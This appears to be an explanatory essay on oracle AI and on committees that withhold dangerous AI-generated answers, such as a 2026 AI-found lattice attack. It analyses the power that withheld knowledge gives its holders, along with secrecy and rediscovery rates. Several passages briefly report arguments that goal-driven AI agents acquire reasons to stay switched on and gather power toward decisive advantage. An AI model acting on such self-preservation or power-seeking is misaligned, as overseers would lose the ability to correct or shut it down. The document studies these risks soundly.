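# Privileged access to withheld AI-generated knowledge as a source of power

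## Oracles, dangerous answers and the bodies that withhold them

In the study of advanced AI, an oracle is a system designed only to answer questions. It does not run experiments, move money or send messages, and it affects the world only through the people who read its answers. Some researchers think very capable AI would be safer if built as an oracle than as a system that acts on its own. But even a true answer can be dangerous, so some proposals add a withholding body, a group of people who read the answers first and decide which ones to keep from the public.

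The group that withholds an answer from the public still knows it, and the company or government that pays the group may still have it on file. This knowledge can be very valuable in war or business because others cannot look it up.

### Why build a system that only answers questions

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the oracle with two other designs, the genie and the sovereign. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, a genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue goals, which may be long-range. Bostrom's example of an existing oracle is the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and does nothing else.

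A current version of the idea is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that people cannot write down everything they care about, so any goal they give a system that acts will have gaps, and a capable system may reach the goal in ways nobody intended. Almost any goal also gives the system a reason to stay switched on and gather power, because both help it reach the goal. The Scientist AI would have the narrower job of estimating how probable an answer is, given a question and its context. One component would generate theories that explain the data, and a second would use them to answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty. Human scientists would use the system to speed up research, for example in healthcare.

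Some people doubt that a system can answer questions without having goals. *Superintelligence 15* quotes an old reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that a system must plan what to learn and how to think in order to find good answers, and that this planning already requires goals. If he is right, an oracle may be dangerous in much the same way as an agent. Even if he is wrong and the designers succeed completely, the oracle still has owners, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, acknowledged in its introduction that owners could use such systems in "selfish or destructive ways".

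No superintelligent oracle exists, except in the narrow sense that would include a calculator. The leading AI companies put most of their effort into agents. The closest cases today are AI models whose findings or abilities the developer shares only with parties it chooses. For example, Anthropic, an American AI company, has limited its Mythos model to vetted organisations (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

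An episode from the end of 2026 shows most of this arrangement on a small scale. On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers a set of mathematical results, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Unreleased versions of its Claude model had helped to find them. The main result was a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematics behind lattice-based encryption, a family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Only a few people had the result for the two weeks until Anthropic published it on 30 November. The attack turned out to be useless in practice. The Tech Portal reports that outside reviewers estimated that using it against today's encryption would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long.

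### When one party's knowledge harms another

The standard vocabulary for dangerous answers comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom's typology of information hazards covers much more than the familiar case of a weapon recipe reaching a terrorist. Several of its entries describe a simpler situation, in which one party learns something and another is worse off as a result. An enemy hazard arises when an actual or potential enemy obtains information and so becomes a greater threat. A competitiveness hazard requires no hostility; Bostrom's example is a job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more. An intellectual property hazard arises when one firm obtains another's know-how. In an information asymmetry hazard,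 one side of a transaction knows more than the other and the market suffers. For example, buyers of used cars who cannot tell good ones from bad will offer only a low price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

Bostrom also observes that whether information is a hazard depends on whose side one takes. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, the criminal faces an information hazard, though most other people would call the news good. The same holds for withheld answers. If a withholding body learns how to break a common cipher and keeps the method from the public, it reduces the risk from thieves. But the body's own knowledge is an enemy hazard to a foreign government that relies on the cipher, or to a citizen who distrusts the body's employer.

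*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this with a small game. A treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and two players each choose one place to search. If only one player picks the right place, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1/2. With no further information, each player averages 1/2.

Now let an oracle tell one player where the treasure is. She always goes to the right place. Her rival guesses, so half the time he picks the wrong place and she gets 1, and half the time he joins her and she gets 1/2. Her average is

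$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4},$$

and his falls to 1/4. If the oracle tells both players, each is back at 1/2. So her gain comes entirely out of his share, and it exists only while he does not know.

The game has this result partly because its payoffs always sum to 1. Mattsson and colleagues chose games of that type because they make "helpful" and "harmful" easy to define, and they do not claim that most of life works this way. A cure for a disease can benefit people who never learn how it works. Most real answers probably fall between the treasure, where one player's gain is another's loss, and the cure.

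### What a withholding body does and what it has in its hands

A withholding body reviews each answer before anyone outside sees it, and can publish all or part of it, delay it or keep it secret. Software could do some of this work, though people would still have to write the ethical guidelines it applies. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of their system could check whether a prediction would influence the world in ways that breach such guidelines, and block the output if so.

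The closest thing to a real withholding body is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which appeared in public the day before Anthropic published. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* describes it as 21 researchers who advise on how to disclose a break in a cipher, talk to the people affected, and plan for resilience. They take part as individuals, not as representatives of their universities or employers. Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, said the group was independent of the company, which can be true even though Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* describes its members as having worked with Anthropic. Unlike a full withholding body, the group only advises. Anthropic owned the results and decided to publish them.

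A body of this kind may hold three separate things: the answer (in the November case, the attack itself), the method that produced it, and the knowledge that an answer exists.

The method includes the model, the questions its users asked, the computing power, the failed attempts and the work of checking answers. It can be worth more than any single answer because it may yield others. Coin Insider reports that in earlier work, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Claude took about a week to develop an improved attack on a weakened version of a standard cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. A thief who stole only the text of such an answer would have to repeat the checking or risk relying on an attack that might be wrong. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, has urged AI companies to publish their failed attempts,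 because knowing which attacks do not work helps researchers judge which ciphers to trust.

Existence is the hardest of the three to keep secret. Bostrom points out that merely showing that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it, as with the nuclear bomb. He adds that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable and search harder for it.

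In November, word got out that there was a result, though the result itself was still secret. On the Friday before publication, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, wrote that a "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" was coming and that it would not endanger systems in use. On the Sunday, Weis posted a link to the review group's website. Rumours spread anyway, although the result had no practical use. According to The Tech Portal, experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms.

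Institutions sometimes deliberately reveal that a discovery exists but withhold its details. On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), they did not identify the systems concerned.

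### Stored answers and the system that makes more

Someone with access to the archive can read what others have already asked, but access to the oracle itself lets a person ask new questions, including ones that the withholding body has never considered and would not approve. That person can also recover a deleted answer by asking again. Peikert wanted this second kind of access when he called on AI companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to test them. Mattsson and colleagues call access to an oracle a potentially powerful resource. Any real system has limited capacity, so somebody has to choose whose questions it answers.

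A developer can also restrict which questions its models are asked. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop giving the company's models certain mathematical problems because a solution might break encryption. The company also reportedly moved its own research on the subject to a "need to know" basis. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* attributes this account to a report in The Information, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If the account is accurate, the company was trying to avoid having a dangerous answer at all, though someone else may find the weakness first.

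The engineers who build an oracle have a further power, since they may be able to reverse the design choice that limits it to answering questions. *Superintelligence 15* reports Bostrom's view that anyone who can make a good oracle can probably also make a generally capable AI.

### Who becomes a holder

A holder is anyone who knows a withheld answer or can obtain it. The members of the withholding body are holders because they have to read an answer to judge it. The technical staff who run the oracle and keep its logs are also holders, and they may see an answer before any member does. The developer's managers can usually get it by asking their staff. Another holder is the sponsor, meaning the company, state or group of states that funds, hosts or has authority over the body. If the sponsor is a state, some of its agencies can compel disclosure.

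The November results reached people by most of these routes. Anthropic's researchers had them first, then several outside cryptographers, and the US government received drafts before the public did. Three researchers who had reviewed the findings described them to a reporter before publication, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Elected representatives had less access. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that, hours before the papers came out, two members of the House of Representatives were still asking a committee chairman to arrange a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption.

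Holders have privileged access, meaning they can read or use an answer that others cannot. They also have exclusivity for as long as nobody outside their circle has the knowledge. Their edge is any advantage this gives them over others. Bostrom warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that for many insiders access to classified information is "the chief source of their power".

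### Four sample answers

What a holder could gain depends heavily on what the answer is. Four imagined answers cover much of the range.

The first is a way to break a widely used cipher. Many ciphers rely on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. In a small example from Hindustan Times, anyone can multiply 1,009 by 7,919, but finding those two factors from 7,990,271 takes much longer, and real ciphers use numbers hundreds of digits long. Anyone with a shortcut for reversing the calculation could read private messages, medical records and bank transfers, including any encrypted traffic they had saved earlier. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

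The case for withholding an answer is clearest when the answer is a recipe for a dangerous pathogen. Bostrom uses the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen as an example of a data hazard, where the specific details create the risk. Someone who held the recipe could use it to prepare a vaccine or make a threat, but would find it hard to make money from it openly.

The third sample is a cheap manufacturing process that also makes weapons easier to build. Withholding it is a large loss to the public, which goes without the cheap goods as well as the weapons. A sponsor that owns factories could use the process to make both.

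The last kind of answer is a discovery that will move market prices, such as a new battery material that makes an existing mine worthless. A body might withhold such an answer for only a week while experts check it, but a holder could trade on it during that week. The lattice results show how easily a withheld answer comes to matter to investors. While rumours about cryptocurrencies circulated, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had an advance copy and could have kept quiet and traded. Instead, he said publicly that he did not believe the result affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "help defuse economic uncertainty".

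## The argument that withholding knowledge gives power to those who hold it

Had the lattice attack worked in practice, a government with an advance copy might have gained far more from it than any trader.

Bostrom raised the general worry in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would be "a source of immense power". Whoever operates it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, by which he means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He adds that this power might be illegitimate and that the operator might not use it for the common good.

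Bostrom thinks a sovereign could do better in this respect, because its designers could give it goals that favour no person or group, and it could resist later attempts to change them. The people who control an oracle make every decision about how to use its answers. That control is the reason for building an oracle, and it also makes the operator powerful. Limiting the system to answers does little to limit the operator, who could ask for step-by-step instructions or even the source code of a genie.

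Bostrom was writing about control of a whole oracle. A withholding body might control only the stored answers, and for those the argument needs five premises:

1. Someone must know an answer in order to judge it dangerous.
2. The answers that people judge dangerous tend to be the ones that give leverage over others.
3. Outsiders lack the answer for some time.
4. The holders or their sponsor can act on it.
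5. Nothing effective stops them.

If all five are true, the holders and their sponsor gain an advantage that grows with the danger of what they withhold. Good judgement about what to publish does not prevent this, because a body that publishes every harmless answer and withholds only the dangerous ones ends up with an archive of the most powerful answers.

### Whether anyone has to know the answer

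A reviewer who reads a complete attack on a cipher to judge whether it is dangerous learns the attack. But reviewers can sometimes judge an answer without reading all of it. Bostrom points out that many mathematical claims are hard to prove, but a simple mechanical procedure can verify a finished proof. Software might confirm that an attack works and then show the reviewers only a summary of which ciphers are at risk and how much computing the attack needs.

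Showing reviewers only a summary is a good safeguard for some answers but not for others. Pathogen recipes and manufacturing processes are nearly useless without their details. A reviewer who has seen only a summary of a cipher break cannot read anyone's messages, though she now knows which cipher is worth attacking. A summary of the battery discovery offers no protection, because a trader needs to know only that a new material will soon make a certain mine worthless.

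A body could also destroy an answer after reviewing it. This works best for long and exact answers. No reviewer can memorize a genetic sequence of many thousands of letters, but she may well remember the central idea of a cipher attack. The staff would also have to delete the logs and block anyone from asking the question again.

Bostrom mentions a more thorough option, an oracle that refuses a question whenever it predicts that answering would lead to a catastrophe, as defined by some rough criteria. Nobody would have to read the dangerous answer, but people would need to trust the oracle's prediction about an answer they had never seen. The engineers who set the criteria could presumably also loosen them.

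### Danger and leverage

An answer is usually dangerous because it lets someone do things to other people that they cannot prevent, and the same ability gives the holder leverage. With a cipher break, the danger to the public and the holder's power are almost identical, because both come from the ability to read the public's messages. So a body that sorts answers by danger also unintentionally sorts them by their value to anyone willing to do harm.

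Danger and advantage are much less closely linked for other answers. The pathogen recipe is the most dangerous of the four samples, but a disease that spreads easily may come back to the country that released it, and a state that hadn't first vaccinated its own population could destroy itself. The battery discovery kills nobody, and its holder could profit from it within an hour. Judging by these two cases, it is false that more dangerous answers give their holders a greater advantage. The claim is closer to the truth for answers whose harm the holder can aim at other people.

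The four samples also differ in what else a holder needs and in what might stop her.

| Withheld answer | What a holder could do with it | What else the holder needs | What might stop the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to break a common cipher | Read private messages, records and transfers | Copies of the encrypted traffic and enough computing power | Very little, if the reading stays secret |
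| A pathogen recipe | Threaten or kill people, or prepare a vaccine | A laboratory, skilled staff and protection for its own side | The disease could spread back |
| A cheap process that also helps to make weapons | Undersell rivals, or arm at lower cost | Factories | Rivals and inspectors can study what the factories make |
| A discovery that will move market prices | Trade before prices change | Money | Trading laws, and records of who traded |

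### Time, means and restraint

How soon outsiders get the answer depends on leaks and on how fast others rediscover it. A trader may need only a day's lead to benefit, while a sponsor that has to build factories needs years. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom notes that copying an idea and putting it to work takes time and effort, so the originator may keep an effective monopoly for a while even after publishing it.

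Many holders of withheld knowledge cannot use it. A mathematician who learns how to break a cipher cannot use the method without intercepted messages to decrypt, while an intelligence agency may have years of them on record. The sponsor therefore often stands to gain much more than the person who read the AI's answer.

*Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion hosted by Katja Grace (2014), includes a historical version of this point. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by attacking Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace thought American domination was plausible, but observed that it would have been hard for any small group inside the country to achieve. These are informal comments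 about events that never happened, but Grace's observation applies well to a body that withholds knowledge, because the physicists who knew how to build the bomb did not command the bombers.

A company has more means than a committee, but a state may take them away. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without being punished. If he is right, a company's government could end up with the company's advantage.

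The remaining premise is that nothing effective stops the holders. Even without a rule against use, a holder may fear for her reputation, or fear retaliation from a state that finds out she has been reading its messages. Enforceable rules might add to these fears. How well any restraint works depends partly on how large an advantage the knowledge gives. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* that legal and economic sanctions cannot restrain an agent with a decisive strategic advantage, because sanctions depend on some balance of power. He was writing about machines, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a company or a government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities among the things that could make a coup easier. Most single answers would give a holder far less than a decisive advantage, so courts and rival agencies would still be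 able to restrain her to some extent.

The argument is therefore strongest when a state holds a way to break a cipher. The state already has the encrypted traffic and the computers to decrypt it, and its targets may never notice. The argument is weak when a committee of professors holds a recipe for a pathogen.

### Four kinds of power

So far, power has meant the ability to use an answer. People who worry about withheld knowledge often don't distinguish this from three other kinds of power: making threats, controlling what gets asked and published, and being believed. A rule that blocks one kind may not affect the others.

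The most direct way to gain power from a withheld answer is to use it, but this requires the means to act on it and may give the secret away. An agency can read an enemy's messages unnoticed for a long time, but if it acts on everything it reads, the enemy will eventually suspect the cipher and change it. A careful holder therefore uses only part of what she knows, so her advantage is smaller than the answer alone would suggest.

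People who hold dangerous knowledge can gain power by threatening to use it, even when using it would not benefit them. A state gains nothing by releasing a disease that would also kill its own citizens, but it might gain a lot by persuading others that it would. Bostrom lists a blackmail operation as one way someone might end up releasing an engineered organism. A holder can also threaten to publish. Someone who knows how to break a cipher used by banks can frighten a bank without intercepted traffic or a large computer, because publishing the method would let others do the damage.

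To make either threat, the holder has to convince the target that the answer is real, which reveals that it exists and perhaps some of what it contains. If she carries out a threat to publish, she no longer has a secret. Threats therefore suit a holder who wants one large concession better than one who wants lasting power.

A body that withholds knowledge also has power over which questions people ask and what others may know. Bostrom touches on this in *Superintelligence* when he writes that an oracle's protocol could matter greatly, meaning the rules for which questions people ask, in what order, and how they report and spread the answers. The body could approve questions about weaknesses in a rival's products and never get to questions about weaknesses in its sponsor's. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because an unasked question produces no answer that anyone could leak.

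Suppose the sponsor owns the mine that the new battery material would make worthless. The mine keeps its value for as long as the body withholds the answer, so the sponsor can benefit without trading on the discovery or building anything. The members may sincerely believe they are still checking the result. A rule that forbids holders to act on withheld knowledge would not stop the sponsor from benefiting, because it gains from the withholding itself.

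The fourth kind of power comes from being believed. In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906) observes that modern life depends on claims that most people cannot check. Even scientists rely on countless results that others obtained. Simmel describes confidence as a state between knowing and not knowing, because a person who knows everything about a matter does not need to trust anyone, and a person who knows nothing about it has no basis for trust.

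He was writing about confidence in other people, but a body known to hold secrets puts the public in much the same state. People know that it has seen something they cannot see. When a member says that a policy is necessary, the public must either defer or object without the evidence. The three US agencies asked for this kind of trust in December, when they did not name the affected systems. Investors had more reason to trust Kobeissi's reassurance about Bitcoin and Ethereum than a stranger's because he had an advance copy. He appears to have used his position honestly, but investors could not confirm that before publication. A holder could keep this power even if the archive contained nothing important, as long as outsiders thought it did.

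### Weber on official secrets

Max Weber, another German sociologist, had a theory of why people who keep secrets for good reasons go on to keep more. He argued in *Bureaucracy* that a political master, whether a king, a parliament or the voters, always faces trained officials as an amateur faces an expert. The officials, he thought, then increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. His example of the master's weakness is Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees on the abolition of serfdom failed because officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

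In another passage, which Healy (2006) quotes in *Official Secrets*, Weber calls bureaucratic administration "domination through knowledge". Part of this knowledge is technical and comes from training. The rest comes from holding office, which gives officials a special knowledge of facts and "a store of documentary material peculiar to themselves". The archive of a body that withholds AI-generated knowledge would be such a store, and outside experts would lack access to it even if they were as well trained as the body's reviewers.

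Weber accepted that diplomats and armies need some secrecy, and that firms must hide some things from competitors. But he objected that officials defend secrecy fanatically far beyond these areas, and that they resist a parliament's attempts to gather its own expert knowledge because a badly informed parliament is weak.

A body that withholds AI-generated knowledge would start with a good reason, such as hiding a pathogen recipe. The danger Weber describes is that its members or their sponsor would come to use the same procedure for other purposes, such as hiding an answer that shows the sponsor's main product is unsafe. An outsider cannot tell whether a refusal is justified without reading the answer, and reading it would make the outsider another holder of the withheld knowledge.

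Weber also thought that secrets were safer in a private firm's books than in a public authority's files, which suggests that a company's archive would be harder to inspect than a ministry's. He observed that an enemy who occupies a country needs to replace only the top officials, and the rest will carry on working. An archive of dangerous answers could pass to a new government or owner in much the same way. The people who agreed to its creation may trust the present sponsor without knowing who the next one will be.

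Secrecy can weaken the institution that practises it. According to *Weber* (Harper's, 2009), the secrecy of Germany's national security officials before and during the First World War kept democratic institutions from exposing and correcting mistakes, and so contributed to the country's defeat. The officials gained power at the state's expense. A sponsor that keeps useful answers from most of its own scientists could suffer in the same way.

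Weber based his claims on the history of administration, and they do not establish how often secrecy goes too far. They also fit some bodies better than others, because he was mostly describing career officials with permanent files and treated advisory groups drawn from private life differently. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose researchers advise as individuals, looks more like one of these advisory groups. Weber also did not think being indispensable was enough to make a group powerful. If it were, he argued, slaves would have held power in every economy that depended on their labour.

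### The reply that publication would arm everyone

These worries do not necessarily favour publishing everything, because publishing a dangerous answer gives it to more people who would misuse it without taking it away from those who already have it.

Bostrom makes this case in his paper on openness, by which he mainly means releasing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He agrees that openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he asks what happens if, at some level of technology, attack becomes much easier than defence. His example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and could devastate the natural environment, while protection against it remains too expensive. If many independent groups could make it, he expects that one would eventually release it, whether by accident, for blackmail, in a war or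 out of a wish to end the world.

Some simple arithmetic shows the force of this. Suppose that each group with the recipe has a 1% chance of releasing the organism in any year, independently of the others. With $n$ groups, the chance of at least one release in a year is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n.$$

That comes to 1% for a single group, about 10% for ten groups and about 63% for a hundred. The 1% is invented, and real groups would not be fully independent, since they might all fear the same retaliation. But the risk rises with the number of groups whatever the exact figure. By the same formula, a single group that kept the recipe for a hundred years at 1% a year would also run a 63% risk, which is a reason to destroy such an answer after review instead of storing it.

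Bostrom's second objection to openness applies when the withheld knowledge is a method for building more capable AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders are close together, and one that stops for six months to make its system safe may lose its lead to a less careful rival. A developer that keeps the method to itself can pause for longer without losing its lead, though it might not do so.

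The reply is convincing against the claim that publishing the pathogen recipe would be fairer than withholding it, but much less convincing for the other samples. Publishing the battery discovery gives nobody a weapon and ends the holder's chance to trade on it. Publishing a cipher break helps thieves, but it also warns the cipher's users, who may be able to switch to another. If they can, the argument mainly supports withholding the break until they have switched.

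Publication would not give everyone equal power, either. Bostrom observes that when algorithms are public, computing power becomes relatively more important, so influence depends more on existing wealth and power. If a cipher attack requires an enormous computer, publishing it might only extend the advantage from one company to a few large states. That could still benefit the states that would otherwise lack it.

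Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that few people should have the answer. It doesn't settle who they should be, whom they answer to or whether they may use what they know, so it gives no reason to trust whichever few get the answer first. Bostrom, for instance, thinks global coordination may be easier if fewer actors start out with advanced AI, but he says that a coordinated world could reflect the wishes of many people or only those of a narrow group.

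Bostrom also distinguishes several forms of openness. A project can be open about its goals and governance while keeping its technical details private, and he generally welcomes this because it may build trust and let outsiders supervise the project's plans. By the same logic, a withholding body could publish its rules, the names of its members and sponsor, and the number of answers it has withheld, without publishing the answers. This would mainly limit its power over what gets asked, and would do little to stop a member from privately using an answer. Rivals might also infer from the number alone that there is something to look for.

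A body might also promise to publish each answer once the danger has passed. This promise is weak if the sponsor can cancel it, because the sponsor will be most tempted to do so when the answer is worth the most. Bostrom describes the same problem with AI developers, who might share their work now but plan to stop when the technology becomes critical. If they can reverse their policy then, their present openness does not credibly commit them to sharing the benefits later.

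## How long withheld knowledge stays exclusive

A sponsor that breaks its promise to publish an answer has an advantage only until someone outside learns the same thing, and it has limited control over when that happens. An employee may leak the answer, or a spy may steal it. Outsiders may infer it from the sponsor's behaviour or from the fact that an answer exists. Another researcher may also discover it independently.

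### Leaks and inference

A leak can end exclusivity for a whole archive at once. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that one of the flaws made public this way made the WannaCry worm possible. The NSA knew it had lost those secrets, but if a foreign agency copies an archive and keeps quiet, the original holders will go on planning as though nobody else had it.

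Inference is slower and usually gives outsiders only part of the answer. For example, Herr and colleagues write that anyone who had followed the security researchers Tavis Ormandy and Natalie Silvanovich for a few months in 2017 would have concluded that Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine contained flaws worth looking for, without knowing what the flaws were.

A withholding body could give similar clues. If it publishes its oracle's findings on nine ciphers and none on the tenth, people will wonder about the tenth, especially if the sponsor then stops using it. Even a harmless publication can help outsiders, because finding one software flaw often leads people to similar ones. With the battery discovery, a trader who sees the sponsor selling its shares in a mine can sell too, without learning any chemistry.

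### A half-life for secrets

Independent rediscovery is easier to model. Suppose outsiders rediscover a share $r$ of the remaining secrets each year. After $t$ years, the share that is still exclusive is $(1-r)^t$. Half the secrets are gone when this equals 1/2, which gives a half-life of

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-r)}.$$

If outsiders rediscover 10% of the remaining exclusive answers each year, the half-life of exclusivity is about 6.6 years. If each answer also has an independent 5% chance of leaking each year, the share that stays exclusive from one year to the next is $0.90\times0.95$, and the half-life falls to about 4.4 years. The 5% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure for an archive of AI-generated answers.

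Researchers have estimated rediscovery rates for one kind of secret, the zero-day, which is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Governments keep some zero-days secret for spying, and critics object that criminals or other states may find the same flaws. The objection is weak if rediscovery is rare, so two groups tried to measure how often it happens in 2017.

### The RAND study

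*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), a RAND report, examines 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. The records cover 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group of researchers code-named BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone had since made the underlying flaws public. They then divided the period into one-year windows and removed from each the flaws that were public before it began. In the median window, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the remaining flaws, which the formula converts to a half-life of 11.7 years.

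But the same report contains a much shorter estimate of how long a flaw survives before someone else discloses it. Ablon and Bogart based it on 127 of the exploits, allowing for flaws that were still secret when the data ended. The median was 5.07 years and the mean 6.9. If the risk of disclosure is constant, a mean of 6.9 years implies a risk of about 13.5% a year, more than double the figure people usually quote from the study.

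Part of the gap probably comes from which flaws each calculation included. The survival estimate left out flaws in products no longer maintained, flaws that programmers had accidentally removed while rewriting code, and flaws whose status was uncertain. The 5.76% is a median of windows that varied a great deal, so it gives little weight to bad years. Five years is a better guide than twelve to how long a typical zero-day will last.

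Even five years may be an overestimate. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the data are few and possibly unusual, and that they show when flaws become public, which is not quite what worries the critics. If a Russian or Chinese agency had found one of BUSBY's flaws and used it quietly, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the flaw as still secret. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller named Brown thought exploits lasted closer to one year on average, and three at most.

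A secret can also become worthless while it is still exclusive. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers changed the code, and that independent rediscovery was a less common cause. Someone who has secretly broken a cipher faces the same risk if its users switch to another cipher for unrelated reasons.

### The Harvard study

Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 reports of flaws from public records and some records that Google supplied. Nearly all the flaws were serious, and they affected the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The researchers counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. In the original version of their paper, from July 2017, they estimated that people rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. At 20% a year, exclusive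 knowledge of a flaw has a half-life of 3.1 years.

They lowered the estimate that October because many of the apparent duplicates in the Chrome database had come from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The corrected share was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, so 20% is now close only to the Android figure.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Where the rate comes from | Half-life by the formula |
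|---|---|---|
| 5.76% | Ablon and Bogart, median one-year window | 11.7 years |
| 10.8% | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 6.1 years |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all software | 5.1 years |
| 13.5% | Implied by the mean life in Ablon and Bogart | 4.8 years |
| 20% | Herr and colleagues, top of the original range | 3.1 years |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 2.8 years |

The two groups measured different things. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws that an attacker could use, often in Microsoft products, and outsiders had years to find them. The Harvard data cover serious flaws in open-source software, whether or not they were easy to exploit. A second report of one of these flaws was likely only between the first report and the public fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw that has already been fixed. Criminals who found a flaw would not have reported it. Herr and colleagues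 therefore think their counts are probably too low, and they decline to say how well the rates apply to an intelligence agency's stock.

The constant yearly rate fits the data poorly. For Android, 13.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month. At that pace the figure would have reached 83% after a year, but it was only 21.9%. This is partly because reporting stops once a flaw is fixed. Several people also tend to find the easy flaws quickly, which leaves the hard ones. RAND's data show a milder version of the same pattern, with a quarter of the exploits dead within about 18 months and another quarter still alive after nine and a half years. The half-life therefore understates the risk to a new secret and overstates the risk to one that has lasted several years.

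Knowledge of the most dangerous software flaws may also stay exclusive longer. Bugcrowd, which helps companies pay outsiders for reporting such flaws, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its records and 28.1% of those one step below. Severity is only a rough measure of danger, but if the pattern holds more widely, a body that withholds the most dangerous knowledge would tend to keep what outsiders are slowest to find.

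### When a rival's model catches up

Both studies use data from before AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview began finding flaws on a large scale. AI will probably cause flaws to be rediscovered at a higher rate by increasing the amount of searching. It may also change the pattern of rediscovery, because many searchers would be using similar tools.

Ablon and Bogart suggest that BUSBY's flaws stayed secret partly because private researchers and public bug hunters look for different flaws with different techniques. They note that several people could find even deeply buried flaws if everyone searched in the same way. Two AI models trained on much the same text and code may search in nearly the same way. One company's model could find a flaw that no person would have found for ten years, and a competitor's model could find it four months later.

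Exclusivity would then end in a step. Let $L$ be the time a rival needs to build a comparable model, and let $p$ be the chance that the rival soon finds a given answer once it has one. The share of answers still exclusive is

$$(1-r)^t \text{ before } L, \qquad (1-p)(1-r)^t \text{ after } L.$$

If $r$ is RAND's 5.76%, $L$ is four months and $p$ is an invented 80%, about 98 of 100 withheld answers are still exclusive just before the rival catches up, and about 20 are soon afterwards. A holder who relied on the twelve-year half-life would have expected nearly all of them to stay exclusive.

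The four-month figure comes from measurements of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These models matter for exclusivity because once one is downloaded, its developer cannot refuse to answer a dangerous question or see who asked it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

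On cyber tasks, the gap between open-weight and closed models has been shrinking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

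Other measurements indicate how uncertain these numbers are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public tests show. If that applied to Epoch AI's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months.

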